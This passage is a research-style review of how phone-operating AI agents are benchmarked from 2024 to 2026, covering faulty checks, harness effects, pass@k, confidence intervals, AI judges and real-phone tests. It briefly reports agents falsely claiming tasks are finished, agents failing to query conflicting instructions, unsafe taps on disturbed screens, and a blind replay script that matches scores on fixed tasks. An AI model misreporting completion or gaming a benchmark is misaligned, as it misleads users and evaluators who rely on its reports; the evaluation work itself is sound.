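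Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, found both checks that marked correct work as failed and tasks that they considered impossible, and defined a "solvable subset" of 103 tasks. Their agent scored 75.9% on the full benchmark and 84.47% on the subset. Excluding the other 13 tasks is disputable, because *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* reports a score of 100% on AndroidWorld. Some of those tasks may be impossible only with certain parameters or on certain installations.

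Task setup can also fail. Before two of the text-message tasks, AndroidWorld creates contacts by operating the contacts app, and it taps "Save" after a fixed delay of one second. If the form is still sliding into place, the tap can miss, and the agent will look for a contact that doesn't exist. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* reports that the contacts were present in all eight of its runs of these tasks, so the fault may be rare, but it could be more common on a slower computer.

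Wang and colleagues and the ScopeAct team were testing their own agents and looking for attempts wrongly marked as failures, so their corrections tend to raise scores. To find attempts wrongly marked as successes, someone would have to review the successful ones for damage that the checks didn't cover, such as a message that also went to three strangers.

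## 2024 to 2026: What rising AndroidWorld scores show

In 2024 the best agent completed 30.6% of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, compared with 80.0% for people. In 2026 developers report scores in the low 80s and above, and *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* reports 100%. The known faults in the checks change scores by only a few points, so agents have become far better at these tasks. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the harnesses, or whether it would carry over to other apps.

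### The scores developers report

In July 2026, *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reported a score of 82.6% for its own phone-operating model, using AndroidWorld's public grading script. It also lists 80.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1, 70.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Pro and 56.0% for Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus. Later models from OpenAI and Anthropic appear in the MobileWorld results below.

Two higher scores come with more detail about the test conditions. One is from *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that users install on the phone as an ordinary app. The other is from the Midscene project's report on its own run of the phone-control tool. The table compares both systems with M3A, the agent that AndroidWorld's designers built in 2024.

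| | M3A | Coati | Midscene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Score | 30.6% | 86.5% | 93.1% |
| Attempts behind the score | One per task | Average of three per task | One per task |
| Inputs, tools and limits | UI tree; about twice the steps a person needs | Screenshot and UI tree; acts through Android's accessibility service, without ADB | Up to 120 rounds of replanning; modified setup and checks |

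Midscene's team made the benchmark's setup more reliable and changed how the harness judges 11 tasks. For example, the harness now confirms that the contacts and messages a task needs are visible before the agent starts, which prevents the missing-contact fault described earlier. The changes to judging include accepting recipe quantities without units and setting the minimum screen brightness at 0 instead of 1.

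These corrections look reasonable, but they make the score harder to compare with others. In the first round, Midscene's agent passed nine of the 11 tasks. Even if all nine had failed the original checks, it would have completed 99 of the 116 tasks, or 85.3%. The new checks therefore added at most eight percentage points to its score.

Other teams' tests of the same agents sometimes give very different results. *AndroidFlux* compares published scores with its own measurements:

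| Agent or model | Published | Ordinary emulator | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4% | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 67.9% | 66.4% | 67.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 69.8% | 70.7% | 63.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 69.0% | 69.8% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 69.4% | 75.9% | 66.4% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3-32B | 73.3% | 68.1% | 65.5% |
| FinalRun | 97.4% | | 71.6% |

On the ordinary emulator, the first six results are all within seven points of the published scores, and three are higher or almost identical. FinalRun is the exception, at 26 points below its published score. Ying and colleagues measured about 59% for both FinalRun and Midscene.

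Test conditions may explain part of that gap. Ying and colleagues ran Midscene with a different Gemini model from the one in Midscene's own report, and they were comparing rival agents with one they had built. Developers also know which settings suit their own agents best. Still, a 34-point gap between two tests of Midscene is a good reason to distrust rankings that combine scores from different teams.

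### The same model in different harnesses

AndroidWorld measured the effect of the harness by running each model in two versions of M3A. The full version gives the model guidelines for operating a phone and adds a reflection step after each action. In this step, the model compares the screens before and after the action, then briefly summarizes what it tried, whether it worked and what to do next. These summaries become the agent's memory of the task. The simple version omits the guidelines and the reflection step.

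| Model, reading the UI tree | Simple version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.8% | 30.6% |

All three models did better with the full version, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the choice of model mattered more. With the full version, GPT-4 Turbo completed three times as many tasks as Gemma 2. More elaborate harnesses didn't always help. Adding marked screenshots reduced GPT-4 Turbo's score to 25.4%. On a set of small web tasks adapted for phones, it scored 67.7% with the simple version and 59.7% with the full one. *AndroidWorld* suggests that simple tasks may gain little from sophisticated prompting.

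By 2026 the choice of harness could matter as much as the choice of model. Ying and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash in four harnesses on the same device and task instances. It scored 86.5% in Coati, 77.6% in the open-source agent Artemis, and about 59% in FinalRun and Midscene. That 27-point spread is slightly larger than the 24-point gap between Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.7 Opus in *HyMobileAgent*. Extra tools don't explain Coati's lead over Artemis, which scored 76.5% when it could also use ADB.

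Coati's software does some of the work that other harnesses leave to a large model. For simple steps, it lists possible actions based on the elements on the screen, and a smaller model picks one without having to give coordinates. Before the agent taps a button such as "Send" or "Save", another model call checks whether the screen shows every value the task requires. This is meant to catch errors such as ordering two copies when the user asked for three.

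Coati also checks whether each action had an effect and whether the task is finished when the agent says it is. These checks reduced false claims of completion by about a third, but the success rate stayed about the same, so they probably don't explain Coati's higher score. They do make the agent's reports more trustworthy, which matters to a user who isn't watching the screen.

None of these experiments measures how much of the rise since 2024 came from models and how much from harnesses. A more direct test would be to run M3A, with its original prompts, on a 2026 model.

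### One attempt or three

Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent completes in at least one of k attempts. Midscene reports a pass@1 of 93.10% (108 tasks), a pass@2 of 95.69% (111 tasks) and a pass@3 of 97.41% (113 tasks).

If every task had the same 6.9% chance of failure on each attempt, an agent would fail all three attempts on about one task in 3,000. Midscene's agent did so on three of 116. Its failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, and retrying those tasks helps less than the pass@1 score suggests.

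D'Oro and colleagues argue that pass@k, the general form of this measure, is unsuitable for agents that operate devices. Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where a programmer can test several candidate programs separately and keep one that works. But a phone agent's failed attempt can change the phone or affect other people. If the agent sends a message to the wrong person on its first attempt, succeeding on the second doesn't undo the mistake.

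They also prove that, on a benchmark that never varies, the expected score of the blind replay script described earlier exactly equals the original agent's pass@k. A high pass@3 on such a benchmark could therefore come from a program that takes no input from the screen. Pass@1, averaged over several runs, is closer to what a user would experience.

### How precise is a score on 116 tasks?

Across the three seeds described earlier, M3A's scores ranged from 26.3% to 33.2% and averaged 29.0%. AndroidWorld also reports a run on an emulated Pixel 5 with Android 12, instead of the usual Pixel 6 with Android 13, in which M3A scored 28.4%, well within that range. This is modest evidence that the agent didn't depend on one screen layout, although both phones are Google models and their Android versions are only one apart.

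Results still vary when the seed is fixed. In 20 repeated trials of selected tasks with identical parameters, the same agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The designers attribute this to randomness in the model. They had tried to reduce that randomness by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero.

A confidence interval gives a range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a score. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate p in n attempts,

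centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Midscene's pass@1 score gives p = 108/116 = 0.931 and n = 116. The centre is 0.917 and the half-width is 0.047, so the interval runs from 87.0% to 96.5%. For a single run with a score of 86.5%, it would run from 79.1% to 91.6%. The two intervals overlap considerably, so a lead of six or seven points in one run is weak evidence that one agent is better.

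The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly near 0% and 100%. An agent that completed all 116 tasks would get an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never fail. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 96.8% to 100%.

Both formulas assume that an agent has the same chance of passing each of the 116 tasks and that each result is independent of the others. But tasks differ in difficulty. An agent may pass some every time and fail others every time, so its total varies less between runs of the same 116 tasks than the formulas predict. For new tasks or apps, the formulas can underestimate the variation, because tasks in one app share screens and controls, and a single weakness can cause several failures. Three of the seven failures that Midscene lists for its first round were in the recipe app.

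D'Oro and colleagues propose a hierarchical bootstrap to account for this structure. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results. Their method works as follows:

1. Within each app, draw the same number of task types as before, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each task type, draw again from the versions tested, which may differ in data, appearance or starting screen.
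3. For each version, draw again from the repeated attempts.
4. Calculate the success rate for each app and average across apps, so that an app with many tasks doesn't dominate the score.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

They tested the method on simulated results with a known true success rate, which a 95% interval should contain 95% of the time. When they resampled only the repeated attempts, the interval contained it 17% of the time. Resampling the versions too raised this to 56%, and also resampling the task types raised it to 95%. Repeating the same tasks many times can therefore produce a misleadingly narrow interval for the agent's wider ability.

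The researchers compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 on their own benchmark, DigiWorld. Each model made 20 attempts at each of 387 task types in 15 purpose-built apps. Claude and Gemini had similar scores with overlapping uncertainty intervals, while GPT-5.4 was clearly behind. With the usual formula, the researchers would have named a winner between Claude and Gemini on three apps where the hierarchical bootstrap showed that the ranking was too uncertain.

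DigiWorld also lets researchers change one feature at a time. Changing only the visual theme moved Claude's success rate up or down by an average of 16 percentage points. Changing the stored data moved it by 17 points, and changing the starting screen moved it by 14. Some of this is probably the model's own randomness, since two attempts at an identical task can also have different results. AndroidWorld varies task details but doesn't systematically vary the theme or starting state, so its scores don't measure most of this sensitivity.

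### Different tasks in mostly the same apps

Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VenusBench-Mobile*, built a harder test on AndroidWorld's framework. It has 149 tasks in AndroidWorld's 20 apps and seven others, and the agents see only screenshots. Success rates were around 50 percentage points lower on average than on AndroidWorld. In the best agent, Gemini 3 Pro planned the steps and UI-Venus-72B, a model trained to operate screens, carried them out. It completed 36.9% of the tasks, with large differences between categories:

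| What the task requires | Tasks | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete an AndroidWorld-style task despite calls, crashes or pop-ups | 16 | 75.0% |
| Work out a vague instruction, such as one that names no app | 16 | 56.3% |
| Explain or find a function in an app | 22 | 54.6% |
| Gather and compare information across many pages | 34 | 41.2% |
| Find something that meets several conditions | 10 | 40.0% |
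| Handle follow-up requests or changes of plan | 10 | 20.0% |
| Draw a shape or mark part of an image | 9 | 11.1% |
| Notice a conflict between the instruction and the phone | 22 | 4.6% |
| React to information that changes on the screen | 10 | 0.0% |

The tasks in the first row are the closest to AndroidWorld's, because Gong and colleagues adapted them from it. The best agent completed 12 of the 16 despite interruptions, which suggests that it is fairly robust at routine tasks. In one of the conflict tasks, the user asks the agent to delete "all 3 notes" in a folder that contains four. The agent should ask what the user wants, but the best agent handled only one of the 22 conflicts correctly. A high AndroidWorld score is little evidence that an agent will avoid a mistake like this, which could delete something the user wanted to keep.

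Gong and colleagues also tested agents on 20 tasks in five settings: the original, a Chinese instruction, a reworded English instruction, a dark theme and a tablet screen. The best agent completed only three of the 20 tasks in all five settings, and most agents completed none. The best agent's low stability score comes largely from tasks it couldn't do in the first place. It completed between five and seven tasks in each setting, so it could have completed at most five in all of them. Gong and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they describe the result as near-zero success under environment variations.

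Some changes had a larger effect. GPT-5.1, paired with the same UI-Venus model, completed eight of the 20 original tasks but only three with Chinese instructions and four on the tablet. With so few tasks, these differences are imprecise, but most agents also did worse on the tablet than on the original phone.

### Calls, pop-ups and rotated screens

In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested everyday disturbances more directly. They changed the source code of Android apps to add seven kinds: overlays, promotions, larger text, screen rotation, incoming calls, notification banners and keyboard problems. They then gave two agents 35 tasks with and without the disturbances. Both agents used GPT-5.5 and had three attempts of up to ten steps each. GPT-5.5 also judged the results.

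| Agent | Pass@3, clean | Pass@3, disturbed | Safety score, clean | Safety score, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-E | 40.0% | 25.7% | 100% | 80.0% |
| AppAgent | 40.0% | 8.6% | 100% | 54.3% |

The safety score is the share of attempts in which the agent avoided actions or consequences that the researchers marked as unsafe. Its fall is arguably more worrying than the drop in completed tasks, because an agent that taps the wrong thing on a disturbed screen can do more harm than one that gives up.

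AppAgent's pass@3 fell from 14 tasks on clean screens to three, too large a drop to dismiss as chance. Mobile-Agent-E's fell from 14 to nine, which could be chance. Their identical clean-screen scores didn't predict how far each would fall. AppAgent targets elements while Mobile-Agent-E uses coordinates, but the agents differ in too many other ways to identify what caused the gap in their results.

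These results are weak evidence of how the best agents of 2026 would perform. Both agents failed 60% of the tasks on clean screens despite having three attempts, while human testers completed all the sample tasks they tried within ten steps. An agent that scores 90% on AndroidWorld might handle the same disturbances much better, as the interrupted tasks in VenusBench-Mobile suggest.

### MobileWorld: longer tasks across several apps

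Like AndroidWorld, MobileWorld runs on emulators, but its tasks are longer and more often involve several apps. Its designers host the servers for some of the apps, so the harness can check data such as a chat server's database as well as the phone. The results here cover the 117 of its 201 tasks that an agent can complete through the screen alone, without calling external tools.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) gives scores for the same models on both benchmarks:

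| Model | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-235B-A22B | 76.7% | 39.7% | 37.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 69.8% | 43.9% | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 63.7% | 12.8% | 50.9 |

The researchers repeated three of the published results with three seeds each and came within about 1.5 points, so reporting errors probably didn't cause the gap. The order of the models also changed. MAI-UI led GUI-Owl by seven points on AndroidWorld but trailed it by four on MobileWorld. Qwen3-VL was only six points behind GUI-Owl on AndroidWorld but 31 behind on the longer tasks. An AndroidWorld score alone is therefore a poor predictor of performance on longer tasks.

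Newer models have closed much of the gap. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, reports that the team's 27-billion-parameter model completed 82.1% of the 117 tasks within 50 steps and 85.5% within 100. The report lists 70.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 67.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 95% Wilson interval for the 82.1% score is about 74% to 88%, so the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

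MobileWorld's tasks are fixed, which is why the blind script could outscore the model it copied. AndroidWorld partly avoids this weakness. A model that had seen successful attempts at MobileWorld's tasks during training could do well without reading the screen carefully. Qwen-UI-Agent's score doesn't show whether it did this.

### General skill or familiarity with 20 apps

Several results suggest that agents have become competent at routine phone tasks. AndroidWorld randomizes task parameters, so an agent cannot complete most tasks by repeating an earlier solution. Independent tests of released models mostly produced scores close to the published ones, and the best agent in VenusBench-Mobile completed three-quarters of its AndroidWorld-style tasks despite interruptions. Scores also rose on MobileWorld, where the tasks are longer than AndroidWorld's and many of the apps are different.

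Other evidence suggests that developers have adapted their agents to the benchmark. AndroidWorld's apps and task types have been public since 2024, so developers can study each failure and adjust their prompts. *AndroidFlux* describes the version of FinalRun it tested as M3A with "app knowledge" added. Such knowledge is useful, but when it covers only the benchmark's apps, the score overstates how well the agent would do in unfamiliar ones.

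The lower scores on harder tests don't show whether agents depend on familiar apps. VenusBench-Mobile keeps AndroidWorld's apps and mainly changes the tasks, so its results show that the tasks are harder. MobileWorld changes both the apps and the tasks, so its scores can't separate the two effects. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers would need to test agents on routine tasks in apps that no agent had seen.

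DigiWorld comes closest, because D'Oro and colleagues built its apps themselves and many of its tasks are ordinary, such as sending a payment or finding an account balance. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 45.7% of the tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. On AndroidWorld, *HyMobileAgent* lists a slightly newer version of Claude at 56.0% and a slightly newer version of Gemini at 80.2%. Gemini's 24-point lead there did not appear on DigiWorld, which suggests that some of it is specific to AndroidWorld or to the harness, although the two results also come from different model versions and harnesses. Running the same two models in one harness on both benchmarks would give a much clearer answer.

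## 2026: The same agents on physical phones

DigiWorld's apps are unfamiliar to agents, but nobody uses them in daily life. In 2026, researchers at several Chinese companies tested agents on physical phones, in live commercial apps with signed-in accounts. The best score ranges from 50% to 97.5% depending on the test, and the same model can do well in one company's test and poorly in another's.

### Why test on real phones, and what it costs

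Xiaomi's *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) says that many commercial apps detect emulators and won't run reliably on them. It says emulator tests also miss interruptions in those apps, such as expired logins, permission requests, payment checks and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated programs). Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* adds to this list changing content, network faults and the frequent pop-ups in China's "super apps", which combine many services. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used physical phones because emulators often crashed and failed to support account logins.

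*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, offers some evidence that live practice improves an agent. The model initially completed 74.9% of a set of basic tasks. It completed 82.0% after reinforcement learning with live interaction, but 73.9% when it learned from recorded attempts instead. This doesn't show that physical phones are better than emulators for training, because the live environment included both.

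The objections to live testing are mostly practical. *OpenMobile-2* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists login problems, irreversible side effects and costly resets. Alibaba can run about 10,000 simulated environments at once but has just over 100 phones. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 350 tasks that can take up to 40 minutes each, so testing one agent on one phone could take 233 hours. The researchers therefore gave each agent one attempt per task and didn't measure how much its score varies between runs.

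Mistakes can also affect other people. One of Xiaomi's tasks asks the agent to send a private message to Lei Jun, the company's founder, on the video app Douyin. An agent that picks the wrong account messages a stranger. Xiaomi ends payment tasks at the final confirmation page. Sui and colleagues use dedicated accounts and have a person watch every run.

Some precautions remove the obstacles that motivate these tests. The researchers usually log in to the apps beforehand. Alibaba leaves out tasks that depend on a particular past order, shopping basket or bank card, and excludes a run from the score if an expired login or a CAPTCHA stops it. A high score on Alibaba's benchmark is therefore not evidence that an agent can get past a CAPTCHA.

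### Five benchmarks

| Benchmark | Developer | Published in 2026 | Tasks | Apps | Best overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileBench-OL | Xiaomi and universities | January | 1,080 | 80 | 49.9% (UI-TARS-1.5-7B) |
| AndroidDaily | StepFun and universities | May | 350 | 94 | 62.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| RealMobile | Xiaomi | June | 100 | 14 | 85.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| MobileWorld-Real | Alibaba | July | 409 | 104 | 92.2% (Qwen-UI-Agent) |
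| MobileGUI-VBench | vivo | September | 150 | 40 | 87.4% (BlueLM-GUI) |

**MobileBench-OL** uses three phones. It has 310 basic tasks, 340 tasks in less common apps, 60 tasks of at least 20 steps and 60 that require exploration. Another 310 tasks repeat the basic ones with artificial disturbances. At each step of these, the harness has a 20% chance of repeating the action, ignoring it, or showing a loading page or a pop-up, so a six-step task has a 74% chance of at least one disturbance. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score fell only from 61.0% to 56.8%, but the score of M3A, the agent from AndroidWorld, fell from 40.7% to 16.5%. Real pop-ups would be more realistic, but different agents would face different ones.

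Wu and colleagues also tried to make live tests repeatable. After each round, an agent carries out 255 reset tasks, such as switching off a display mode that an earlier task switched on. Human reviewers found that about 94% of the resets worked, which leaves roughly 14 changes in place for the next agent. Some actions can't be undone. For example, an app may allow only one check-in a day, so the check-in task also counts as complete if the screen shows "Signed in today". When the researchers tested the latest app versions two months later, agents' results changed by up to 5%.

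**RealMobile** gives partial credit for sub-goals, but the success rates here count only fully completed tasks. Of its 100 tasks, 57 require more than one app. The hardest category tests whether agents recognise impossible tasks, such as planning a cycling route from Beijing to New York, and refuse risky ones, such as "Delete my Weibo account". Some users would consider that refusal a failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 10 of the 16 tasks in this category.

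**MobileGUI-VBench** requires the agent to consult the user in nearly 40% of its tasks. An agent that goes past a decision about money or private data without handing control to the user fails, even if it does everything else correctly.

AndroidDaily and MobileWorld-Real cover everyday tasks such as shopping, travel and social media. Nearly two-thirds of AndroidDaily's tasks contain three or more constraints. Alibaba's test system includes a second program that simulates the user, so an agent can ask for approval or missing information.

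### Judging a phone that researchers can't inspect

*APPSim-Bench* (2026) explains that researchers often can't read commercial apps' internal records, so tests on physical phones have relied on people or vision-language models to judge success.

Wu and colleagues use rules that identify elements in the UI tree by a form of XPath. For a task that asks the agent to choose a random profile picture in the video app Bilibili, the rules require two taps:

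1. a tap inside the box of an element labelled "Avatar" or "Change Avatar"
2. a tap inside the box of an element labelled "Shuffle"

The agent can reach these buttons by any route. But the rules can break if Bilibili renames a button, and they don't check whether the picture changed.

In a human review of all 1,080 attempts by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the rules' results were correct 97.5% of the time. The rules marked 22 successful attempts as failures and five failed attempts as successes. The researchers had used attempts by UI-TARS-1.5 to write and correct the rules, so the rules may be less accurate for an agent that takes different routes.

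Xiaomi's RealMobile adds text recognition because the UI tree omits some on-screen text. It also uses code to compare information across apps. Even so, its rules can leave part of a task unchecked. In one example, the agent must find three songs on the social network Xiaohongshu and add them to the favourites in QQ Music. The listed sub-goals require the agent to search for the right songs, but none requires the songs to be in the favourites.

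Alibaba's **AutoJudge** shows the whole run to five vision-language models, which vote on whether the agent succeeded, failed or hit an error caused by the environment. Its verdict matched the human label in 618 of 666 runs, or 92.8%. Voting reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if most of the models misread the same detail. In vivo's system, several models must agree before a run counts as a success, and people decide the cases where the models disagree.

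GRADE, the judge for AndroidDaily, uses written guidelines for each task. They list what the agent must do, what it must not do, and how good any text or other output must be. A vision-language model first collects evidence from each step, then checks it against the guidelines. Collecting evidence at each step helps when a crucial detail, such as a price, appears only briefly.

Sui and colleagues compared GRADE's verdicts with human labels for 879 runs:

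| | Humans: success | Humans: failure |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE: success | 188 | 86 |
| GRADE: failure | 25 | 580 |

GRADE agreed with the human reviewers on 87.37% of runs overall. But most of these runs were failures, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed 75.8% of the time. The reviewers failed nearly a third of the runs that GRADE passed.

The effect on an agent's score depends on how good the agent is. Let *a* be the share of failures that the judge passes and *b* the share of successes that it fails. If the true success rate is p, the expected score is

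m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

For GRADE, *a* is 12.9% and *b* is 11.7%. At these rates, a score of 30% corresponds to a true success rate of about 23%, and 62% to about 65%. GRADE would overstate the success of weak agents and slightly understate that of strong ones. The error rates must differ between agents, though, because GRADE passed only 9.7% of all attempts by MAI-UI-8B, the weakest agent, which is below *a*.

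GRADE's agreement also depends heavily on the model it uses as a judge. It was 87.37% with Gemini 3 Pro but 65.6% with GPT-4o, which passed 279 of the failed runs. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the agents under test, and came second to another Gemini model. Sui and colleagues don't report whether GRADE favours agents from the same family as its judge model.

People find these runs hard to judge too. On 100 visually ambiguous runs, GRADE agreed with the expert labels 72% to 73% of the time. Five non-experts given the same guidelines agreed with those labels 56% to 67% of the time.

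### Do emulator rankings hold on phones?

The next three tables list the agents scored on both kinds of benchmark, ordered by emulator score. The first uses Xiaomi's results, with Sui and colleagues' AndroidDaily scores for agents they also tested.

| Agent | AndroidWorld (emulator) | RealMobile (phone) | AndroidDaily (phone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-GUI-0-30B-A3B | 78.9% | 72.0% | |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B | 77.6% | 21.0% | |
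| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 73.7% | 16.0% | 22.9% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Thinking | 71.6% | 26.0% | 19.0% |
| Seed 1.8 | 70.7% | 65.0% | 46.3% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7% | 33.0% | 9.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Thinking | 69.8% | 31.0% | 21.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct | 69.8% | 22.0% | |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct | 69.0% | 25.0% | |
| Step-GUI-8B | 67.7% | 15.0% | 29.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 64.2% | 24.0% | 42.3% |

These are vivo's results:

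| Agent | AndroidWorld (emulator) | MobileGUI-VBench (phone) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.3% | 64.2% |
| BlueLM-GUI | 84.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 84.5% | 59.1% |
| PhoneBuddy | 83.2% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.9% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 81.0% | 49.6% |
| UI-Venus-2.0-9B | 80.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80.1% | 78.3% |
| GLM5.3-Flash | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B | 77.6% | 24.1% |
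| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73.3% | 40.7% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 72.4% | 82.3% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 71.6% | 77.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Thinking | 71.6% | 47.1% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 71.5% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 71.1% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.3% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 66.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64.2% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.8% | 56.9% |

Alibaba's comparison uses MobileWorld, the emulator benchmark with longer tasks:

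| Agent | MobileWorld (emulator) | MobileWorld-Real (phone) | AndroidDaily (phone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent 27B | 82.1% | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2% | 88.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% | 84.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent 35B-A3B | 65.0% | 87.4% | 93.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 62.3% | 72.7% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1% | 86.2% | 93.8% |
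| Kimi K2.6 | 55.6% | 62.6% | 67.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct | 43.9% | 32.4% | 60.9% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B | 17.1% | 33.0% | 61.7% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Between AndroidWorld and the phone benchmark, it is 0.29 in Xiaomi's results and 0.09 in vivo's. When each company's own agent is excluded, it falls to 0.05 and −0.05. AndroidWorld's ranking therefore barely predicts the order of these agents on either phone benchmark.

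Agents' results on MobileWorld and MobileWorld-Real have a correlation of 0.85, or 0.83 without Alibaba's own agents. Alibaba's models range from very weak to very strong, which makes broad agreement between the two benchmarks more likely. The order is less stable among the stronger models. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro is seventh on MobileWorld but fourth on MobileWorld-Real.

Chance partly explains why AndroidWorld scores don't predict how models rank on physical phones. Most of the AndroidWorld scores in Xiaomi's table are close together, and a score of 70% on 116 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points. But chance can't explain the larger differences, such as the one between UI-Venus-1.5-30B and Seed 1.8. Sui and colleagues found that general-purpose models recovered better from slow pages, pop-ups and wrong screens, while models trained specifically to operate screens often repeated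 the same actions. That would help explain why some specialised models do well on AndroidWorld and poorly on phones.

Results also differ between the phone benchmarks. Seven agents appear in both phone columns of the first table. Seed 1.8 ranks first of the seven in both, but the other six are in nearly the opposite order. MAI-UI-8B, for example, is second of the seven on RealMobile and last on AndroidDaily. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 84.7% of the tasks on MobileWorld-Real and 56.9% on MobileGUI-VBench.

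Emulator and phone tests differ in their tasks, apps, judges and often language, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the difficulty of real phones. The direction of the gap also varies, with UI-Venus-1.5-30B scoring 57 points lower on a phone in the first table and Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 28 points higher in the third. Isolating the effect of the phone requires running the same tasks in both settings, as MobileGym's paired comparison does.

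OpenMobile-2 is more encouraging for simulation because it suggests that training without physical phones can improve an agent's performance on them. Yan and colleagues trained an agent on emulators and simulated apps, and its score on SPA-Bench, a real-device benchmark with 340 tasks, rose from 31.9% to 59.6%. The agent also scored 79.9% on AndroidWorld and 50.4% on MobileWorld.

### Why AndroidDaily scores range from 62.0% to 97.5%

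Sui and colleagues' best agent completed 62.0% of AndroidDaily tasks in May 2026. Two months later, Alibaba reported 97.5% for Qwen-UI-Agent and over 90% for several other models.

Newer models account for some of the rise. Sui and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, while Alibaba tested the later Gemini 3.1 Pro. But older models also scored much higher in Alibaba's test. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B scored 21.6% in Sui and colleagues' test and 60.9% in Alibaba's. Sui and colleagues used the "Thinking" variant and Alibaba used "Instruct", but this is unlikely to explain the 39-point gain, because Instruct was the weaker of the two on RealMobile.

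The two teams may not have used the same tasks. *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) introduced an earlier version of AndroidDaily with 235 complete tasks and a separate test of 3,146 single actions. The May 2026 version has 350 tasks and uses GRADE. Alibaba cites the May paper for its results, but it is unclear which judge Alibaba used, because its team writes that it follows each benchmark's official scoring unless otherwise stated, and elsewhere describes AutoJudge as the primary evaluator for its real-device experiments.

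If Alibaba used AutoJudge, the standard of success may also have been lower. In the human labels Alibaba used to check AutoJudge, both "perfect" and "fair enough" counted as passes. GRADE's guidelines are stricter about missed constraints and forbidden actions.

Sui and colleagues also stopped each run after 60 steps or 40 minutes. Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged 30 seconds per step, often ran out of time on long tasks. A longer time limit could raise its score without any improvement in the model.

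Alibaba's 92.2% on MobileWorld-Real is a separate result on different tasks. The judge's errors probably don't explain it, since the error rates from AutoJudge's human check imply a true success rate of about 95%. Excluding environment errors has a larger effect. Human reviewers attributed 4.4% of the checked runs to such errors. If the same share of Qwen-UI-Agent's runs had counted as failures, its score would have been about 88%.

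Qwen-UI-Agent may also benefit from training on Alibaba's phones. The company kept the benchmark's tasks out of training, but the agent practised on the phone system the benchmark uses, which supports more than 150 apps. This advantage can't account for most of the score, because Seed 2.1 Pro, from ByteDance, reached 88.7% on the same benchmark. The 3.5-point difference between the two could be due to chance, given that there are 409 tasks.

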